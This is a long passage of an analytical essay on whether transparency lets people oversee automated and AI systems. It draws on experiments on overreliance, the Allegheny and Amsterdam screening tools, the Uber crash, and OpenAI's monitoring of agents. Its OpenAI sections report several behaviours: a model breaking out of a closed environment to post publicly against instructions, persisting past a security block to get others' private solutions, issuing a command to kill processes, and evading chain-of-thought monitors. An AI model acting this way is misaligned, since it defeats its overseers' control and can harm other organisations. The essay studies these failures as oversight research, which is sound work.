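*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people follow wrong outputs partly because checking them is not worth the effort. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. Many earlier experiments did not meet this condition. For example, when the task is to answer questions about a passage, reading an explanation of the AI's answer may take about as long as reading the passage.

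To test their idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were when working alone. Some participants also saw a line showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line.

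The first of their five studies had 340 participants. On small and medium mazes, the line made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the correct exit more often overall. The line probably helped most there because small mazes are easy to solve without it.

Three further studies changed the effort of checking or the reward for it:

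- A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the line but was harder to follow. People who got the written route accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and did no better than people with no explanation.
- When the line turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so it does not show that such errors would disappear in a larger group.
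- In a study of 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

A rough calculation (not from the paper) shows why the payment matters. At the higher rate, someone who always follows an AI with 80% accuracy earns an average of 40 cents per maze, while someone who checks every suggestion and always finds the right exit earns 50 cents. Checking is therefore worth 10 cents a maze, compared with a fifth of a cent at the lower rate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would be worth only 2.5 cents even at the higher rate. People have less reason to check a system as it gets more accurate, unless checking also gets easier.

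These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the maze is an unusually favourable case because the line includes everything a person needs to verify the answer. An explanation of a loan decision rarely does. Even if the officer knows that debt raised the woman's score, they still have to contact the other lender to find out whether the debt figure is correct. A link to an up-to-date statement from that lender would be more like the line in the maze, because the officer could use it to check the figure.

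Another approach is to make people think before they accept an output. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions" with 200 people. These slow the user down, for instance with a checklist or a delay before answering. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, people performed better with these measures than with explanations. But participants disliked them, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing functions also made people follow correct suggestions less often. In the formula, *c* and *w* both rose, so a bank with an accurate model might catch more errors this way and still make worse decisions overall.

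### When the AI is usually right

If people check less when a system is more accurate, a better system might lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview based on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured this ability, so he knew which decisions were correct. He randomly assigned recruiters either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

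His prediction came from a simple model. A recruiter can follow the AI, or she can study the application, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. If the effort costs her *C*, where a correct decision is worth 1, she studies the application only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. The AI gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and higher signals favour the candidate. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the chance that this one is good is

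*s*ᵏ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹),

where *k* measures how precise the AI is. Suppose *C* is 0.2 and the signal is 0.7. With *k* = 2, the chance is 70%, so the recruiter studies the application and gets the decision right. With *k* = 4, the same signal means a chance of 93%, so she accepts the candidate without looking further and will be wrong 7% of the time. She has made a sensible choice about her own effort, but her employer gets more mistakes from the more precise AI.

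Real recruiters sometimes make mistakes even when they try, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges, but the results partly matched his prediction. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They also scored lower on a measure that combined the correctness of each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The two groups did not differ significantly on correctness alone. The advantage of the less accurate AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves.

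In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) reads the results as showing that recruiters made the correct decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. If he is right, recruiters with the more accurate system did more than ten percentage points worse than if they had always followed it. They would then have overturned at least 12.5% of its correct recommendations even if they corrected none of its mistakes, and about 21% if they corrected half. Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

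He also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference between the groups. The instructions described the better system more warmly, for example as performing "very well" instead of "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. Recruiters practised with their AI on eight applications and got feedback, but this can't have taught them much about the difference in accuracy, because a 75% system gets 6 out of eight right on average and an 85% system gets 6.8. The experiment better supports the claim that people put less effort into checking a system they believe is good than the claim that a better system leads to worse decisions.

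None of the recruiters received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have kept them attentive. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises relevant research. As Buijsman describes the 2024 experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot, and those who got only its answers relied on it more than those who also got explanations. When the chatbot's accuracy then dropped, the group that got only answers kept relying on it as before, and those who had relied on it most at the start did worst overall. Spatola says the reliance people had built up made them less able to detect even obvious errors.

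People performed better with answers alone while the chatbot was accurate, so explanations had a drawback. Whether they are worth it depends on how likely the system is to get worse without anyone noticing. A bank would have reason to worry, because its model learned from past borrowers and might become much less accurate in a recession. Spatola's result also counts against providing explanations only after something has gone wrong, because by then the people who were supposed to notice the failure may have lost the habit of checking.

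Explaining how to use a system may not be enough to prevent this. Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants that tested the use of GPT-4, then a leading language model. On a business problem where the model lacked important context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants without it. The drop was 16% for consultants who had no training and 29% for those who had a brief training session on how best to use the model. Buijsman thinks the trained consultants probably copied its output more readily. Training that showed them the model's typical mistakes might have had a different effect.

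A chatbot's explanation can help people check its answer or learn how it reached that answer. If it sets out the steps of a solution to a puzzle, a reader can judge whether the solution is sound by checking each step, even if the chatbot reached its answer another way. The same applies to a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers. But if a bank's model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debt, the officer needs to know whether debt really influenced the refusal. Otherwise, a well-written reason could persuade the officer to accept a decision that the model made on some other basis.

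### What the null results mean

Buijsman points out that the feature scores and counterfactuals that did little in experiments to improve people's use of AI advice also failed to help people predict what the system would do with new inputs. Someone who understood an explanation should be able to make such predictions. He therefore thinks that the explanations did not make the systems understandable, and that we can learn little from the experiments about what understanding would achieve.

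This is a good reading of the experiments he cites, but it fits the pricing experiments less well. People in those experiments who saw the two-fact formula got better at predicting the model's outputs but did not make better use of its ordinary predictions. In the last experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the same formula made people worse at correcting large mistakes. Even when a warning drew attention to the odd flat, people who could see the formula did no better than those who could not.

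Buijsman could reply that predicting an output takes only a little arithmetic. A person could calculate a price from the bathrooms and square feet without realising that the formula would overprice a small flat with three bathrooms. On this view, being able to predict a system's outputs is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. That seems right, so researchers need a more demanding test, such as asking people where the system is likely to go wrong.

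The more encouraging studies he cites include the maze experiments and one by de Jong and colleagues from 2025. But the maze experiments do not show that people did better because they understood the AI. A person who sees a line go through a wall can tell that the suggested exit is wrong without knowing how the AI chose it. These results are stronger evidence that explanations help people check answers than that they help people understand systems.

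An explanation can also fail before anyone reads it. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, distinguish failures of the system from failures in how users interpret explanations. In a system failure, an explanation may misrepresent the model, or two common methods may explain the same output differently because they make different assumptions. A loan officer might see debt ranked first in one list of reasons and a missed payment ranked first in another. If she then ignored both, a consistent explanation might still have helped her. Bove and colleagues recommend first checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which developers can do without users.

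They also say that an explanation can succeed only if the model's prediction is accurate. This makes sense if the goal is to help someone understand a correct decision. It doesn't suit an overseer looking for mistakes, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output may be the most useful kind for them.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To find out whether understanding helps, researchers would have to produce it in some people and not in others, and then see who catches more errors. Comparing officers who happen to understand a model with officers who don't would not be enough, because the first group might simply be better at the job. Researchers could instead assign loan officers at random to four groups:

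- one group gets the model's outputs and extra practice at judging loans;
- another learns how the model works until its members can predict its outputs and identify the kinds of application it gets wrong;
- another gets the same extra practice as the first group, plus up-to-date records that make each application easier to check;
- the last group gets both the lessons and the records.

All the groups would spend the same time preparing and reviewing, and the researchers would measure *c* and *w* for each. If the lessons alone raised *c* enough to outweigh any rise in *w*, that would support Buijsman's view that understanding improves decisions and that earlier explanations failed to provide it. If officers passed the test of understanding but caught no more errors than the first group, lack of understanding could not explain the result. If only the records helped, the effort of checking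 would be the more likely obstacle. The last group would show whether understanding the model helps people decide which records to look at.

Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers would need about 90 wrong outputs in each group to distinguish reliably between officers who correct 30% of errors and officers who correct 50%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. With a model that is right 90% of the time, that means 30 officers per group reviewing 30 applications each. The required sample would be somewhat larger in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another.

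The choice of errors would matter as much as their number. An officer who understands a model might notice that it treats a student loan like credit card debt, but would have no reason to suspect that a loan on the woman's file had already been repaid.

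## Human oversight observed in working systems

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they chose them, but the staff of an organisation that runs a real system have to notice errors among thousands of ordinary cases. A missed error can leave a child in danger or a family without money. If transparency gives people control, people with information about a system should at least sometimes correct or stop it before the public learns of a failure. Evidence on this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a welfare office in Amsterdam, and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which monitors the AI agents its own staff use.

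### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to "screen in", which means a social worker will visit the family. Since August 2016, they have had help from a risk-scoring tool. It uses administrative records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker also sees the label "mandatory screen-in" and needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

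Some time after the launch, a fault came to light in which database queries returned zeros instead of the true values, so the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people notice when a machine is wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017. Their data cover 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

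Workers often overrode the tool. They dropped 34% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, even though this required a supervisor's approval. When the label was there only because of the fault, they dropped 43%.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

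The tool did not explain its scores or display its inputs. But workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records on the family, which contain hundreds of items. The fault affected the tool's inputs but not the records, so a worker could read about a family's earlier contact with the county even if the tool had counted it as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

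This is good evidence that people can correct an opaque system without an explanation of each output. But they could check the score against the records, so it doesn't show that people can do so without any transparency.

The workers did use the score, which matters because workers who ignored it would also have "corrected" every wrong one. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the share for all reports stayed at around 45%. Wrongly labelled reports also led to a visit more often than the average report. The label may have swayed the workers, or the reports may have been fairly serious anyway, since most of the tool's errors were small.

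The workers dropped 43% of the wrongly labelled reports and somewhat under 34% of the correctly labelled ones. This makes them look unselective by the formula for final accuracy, but the formula does not fit this case well because a correctly calculated label can still point to the wrong decision. For instance, the county may have investigated the same family a month earlier. The recalculated score is also only a forecast, so a child who scores 20 may be safe.

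The workers corrected individual decisions, but they do not seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have done so if the tool had displayed its inputs, since a row of zeros beside a thick case file would look odd. But they also think workers might have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the records. That risk is worth taking seriously, because in the flat-pricing experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who could not.

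### An interpretable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to make its screening model, Smart Check, readable from the start. When residents apply for benefits, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to do the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

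Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality and gender, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them.

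The model was still biased, and reading it was not how the city found out. The city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, and compared the mistakes across groups. The comparison had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

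| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The middle row is the product of the other two. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by that measure, because it flagged so many more of them, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the last row, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Officials could not have determined which measure was right by examining how the model worked. The city chose the middle measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally.

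Staff then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had meanwhile grown, which the city had not checked for.

Reporters could find this out because Amsterdam was unusually open. The city answered a public records request with its code and documentation. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals. This arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results.

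Its tests also showed that caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Few organisations test their existing staff for bias like this before they introduce a model.

### What only the pilot revealed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations than the old process and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first version had wrongly flagged men more often than women, and non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

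The excess of investigations was foreseeable. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose those shares were exactly 50% and 7%, that 7% was also the true share of applications needing investigation, and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance in the training data. Adjusting the odds for the difference gives

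(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a chance of about 9%. On these assumptions, the model would send investigators to 11 people at the threshold for every one who needed investigating. Anyone with the city's documents could have done this sum before the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports says that a higher threshold would easily have solved the problem.

The reversal of the bias was harder to predict, and it may have been partly chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both groups alike. If the model made more mistakes overall, the same 22% relative difference would be less likely to be due to chance.

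The city's account differs from the journalists'. On openresearch.amsterdam, a website where it describes its research projects, the city presents the final evaluation as a partial success. The model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The sources also disagree about whether there was anything to compare the model with, which makes it hard to say who is right. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison was possible. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in a Dutch government database, may explain the confusion. It says that in the pilot, an employee checked the applications that the model had already labelled as worth investigating. That is human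 review, but it does not show whom a caseworker would have picked without the model.

### Who had the power to stop

The people most likely to be investigated had objected early. In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check's data, features and bias tests to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered age a discriminatory risk factor and thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other features, then went ahead. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use, the council had epistemic access to the system but no causal power over it.

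Elected members of the city council had little more influence at that stage. They heard about the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

After the pilot, the project's manager wanted about another year of testing. The decision was up to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs. He ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Openness seems to have helped by giving critics something specific to blame him for.

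The city stopped a faulty system more than a year before the journalists published their findings. But the readable model contributed less to this than the comparison of mistakes across groups, the small scale of the trial and an official who could be voted out. The downside of stopping was that screening went back to caseworkers, whose own biases the city had measured. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, is still misleading. It marks Smart Check as out of use but continues to list the advantages that officials expected before the pilot, including fairer treatment of almost every group.

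### Monitoring AI agents at work

An AI agent may run commands, edit files and send messages for hours on a single task. Nobody can read all of that as it happens, so developers have a second AI model read it. This monitor may see the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and it alerts a person when something looks wrong.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so most alerts from even a good monitor are false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 sessions go badly wrong, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions. Staff then receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. They face the same difficulty as the loan officer with a very accurate model, because they find nothing wrong nearly every time they look.

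OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a limited group of staff's use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During an internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

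In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A security control blocked the first attempt, but the model kept trying. Its chain of thought and its comments to the user openly described what it was doing.

OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of actions can have a result nobody would approve even when each action looks acceptable. A bank could have the same problem with an agent that handles loan applications. The agent might be allowed to read customers' files, search the web and send emails, but nobody would have agreed to let it combine these powers to question an applicant's employer about her.

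OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. After a halt, the user reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that those they missed were all of low severity. Some readers may dispute that rating for one of the missed actions, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention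 of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which people used information about a system to stop it before the public knew anything was wrong. They had a record of the model's actions, few enough users to watch, and the authority to pause it. It is also the least independently checked case, since OpenAI was describing its own conduct. OpenAI's control over this deployment did not extend to all of its agents, some of which attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that same month.

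### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the output

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought depends on what the text contains. Researchers distinguish a chain of thought's faithfulness from its monitorability. Faithfulness is the extent to which its steps actually produced the output, and monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can use it to work out what the model did.

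Suppose a language model refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's debt and partly because of her neighbourhood. If it writes that her income was too low, the reasoning is unfaithful. If it writes only that her debt counted against her, that is true, but a monitor looking for discrimination will find nothing. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research that found this second problem in practice: models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain in which each link can fail separately, running from the model's computation to its written reasoning, to the monitor and, for an agent, to its actions.

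Nobody can read the underlying computation directly, so researchers test faithfulness through behaviour. They may insert a mistake into the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on that step. They may also add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Position* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers change the factor in the question that was presented as decisive in the chain of thought, then check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Bank staff do much the same when they resubmit an application with less debt.

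*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* summarises a study of three such models that also found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice test.

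This makes a chain of thought more useful to an overseer as evidence of misbehaviour than as evidence of good behaviour. If a model writes that it is working around a restriction, as OpenAI's did, someone should check what it did. But a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the model behaved well, because the model may have left out the relevant reasoning.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

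OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI checks the monitor's answers against the truth. The score is in effect the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0.

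Monitors given only the chain of thought, or given everything, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to quirks of the tests.

Most of the loss occurred because Astra's chains of thought were often short and sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, most of the gap closed, but not all of it. On one set of health questions, information that testers had added changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did, so on those questions the answers were more useful than the reasoning for detecting its influence.

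A model's actions alone reveal many destructive acts, such as deleting a database. But they are a poor guide to its intentions, because deliberately bad work can look just like an honest mistake. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to.

When a model completes a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that relies on written reasoning has nothing to read. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning first. This length had doubled roughly every year for six years and had passed 3 minutes with GPT-5.5. The paper forecast, with a lot of uncertainty, that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. The Astra system card mentions tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute which suggest that this ability may have grown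 about tenfold. If the two measurements were comparable and the increase started from GPT-5.5's level, Astra would already have passed the forecast for 2030.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because the model behaved better than Sol in its other tests. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches as well as how much occurs. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's (invented figures), half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third. The monitor's catch rate would have to be half as high for Astra as for Sol to account for the whole improvement.

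The company extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, by outside customers as well as its own staff. Internally, alerts go to people who can stop the work. The company also said that developers would need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning, and that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

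According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because OpenAI had reportedly used a design that other companies might take further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One change that concerned OpenAI was Astra's greater ability to control what its chain of thought contains, but the company is fairly confident that the design did not cause it. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

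OpenAI measured the loss of transparency and disclosed it on the day of release, before anyone had traced a public failure to it. The disclosure let outsiders object. Like Amsterdam's Participation Council, they were informed but had no say in whether the system went ahead.

### What observation can show without a control group

One well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. Allegheny's call workers show that people can correct an unexplained score, and OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can stop a model because of what monitoring reveals. Neither case shows how much difference transparency made, because nobody did the same job without it.

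The fault in Allegheny created a useful comparison between reports that displayed the same score but should have had different ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell from it that workers were responding to something besides the score. They could not tell whether it was the call, the records or the workers' experience, since every worker had all three. If caseworkers in Amsterdam had screened the same 1,600 applications without seeing the model's labels, the dispute about whether the model did better might never have arisen. OpenAI's tests of monitors are properly controlled, because they vary what the monitor can see. They measure what the monitor catches, but not how well a person responds to its alerts.

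The three organisations are also unusual in having disclosed what happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that it is uncommon for organisations to be open about them. If an office's staff overlooked every wrong score and its managers never recalculated them, there would be no study of the failure. Published cases may therefore make oversight look more effective than it usually is.

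A county could easily collect some of the missing evidence by choosing at random which call workers see the inputs behind each score, while everyone keeps access to the records. When the next fault occurred, the county could compare the two groups to see whether the inputs had helped workers notice it or had given them a reason to stop reading the file. This would not require showing workers false scores about real children for the sake of an experiment, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge would be wrong.

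## What investigators needed after three failures

Investigators of a serious failure can obtain records that outsiders never see and insiders may never have looked at. Their reports can show what information existed before the harm, who had it, and whether anyone could have used it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. For each failure, it helps to ask who demanded an explanation and when, which records supplied it, what stayed unexplained, and whether the same information would have let someone intervene earlier.

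### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and a week later the state's governor suspended its permission to test there.

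Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, to investigate transport accidents, so nobody had to complain to get an explanation. The agency looks for probable causes and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared 20 months after the crash.

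Uber gave the investigators the data that the car had recorded, from which they reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software then labelled her and predicted her movement as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
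| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

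The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Her positions over four seconds showed a person walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it designed the software to wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards it braked hard only if that could still prevent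 the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, which in Tempe happened 0.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds suggest that the one-second delay in braking mattered less than the software's failure to predict the woman's path in the four seconds before it. The software limited both how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. By a rough calculation, which is not the NTSB's, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Uber has since raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

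The records also showed that the operator's explanation was wrong. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet for communicating with the system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing her recorded her looking down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. If investigators had accepted her account, as Durán and Jongsma say people generally do, they would have reached the wrong conclusion.

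The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails.

The report doesn't fully explain why the software mislabelled the woman. One passage says it was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and Uber had not designed for jaywalkers. But elsewhere the report says the software could recognise a pedestrian there, and just didn't assume that she meant to cross. So the design explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong labels.

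Engineers could fix much without settling this question. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving. Uber did this partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got similar results on a test track with a dummy.

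If these tests are right, any one of three changes would have prevented the crash: better software, switching on the Volvo system, or an attentive operator. In Yaacov and colleagues' terms, each factor has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing it alone would have changed the outcome. One can therefore blame the operator and still hold that Uber could have prevented the crash in at least two other ways.

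### What Uber could have known

An explanation in the car would almost certainly have come too late. According to the NTSB's braking figures, the operator had to brake fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A useful alert would have had to sound earlier, for instance whenever the software changed its label for an object ahead several times. If such an alert sounded every few minutes in ordinary driving, operators would probably learn to ignore it.

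Information from the months before the crash would have been more useful. Uber's engineers could have known how their software treated an object whose label changed. Its operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

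The camera showed the operator looking down towards her phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. On the same stretch of road 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. If her earlier trips were similar, a supervisor who checked five random moments of video from one of them would have had about an 87% chance of catching her looking down at least once. One glance would have proved little, since operators sometimes had to use the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch more of the recording.

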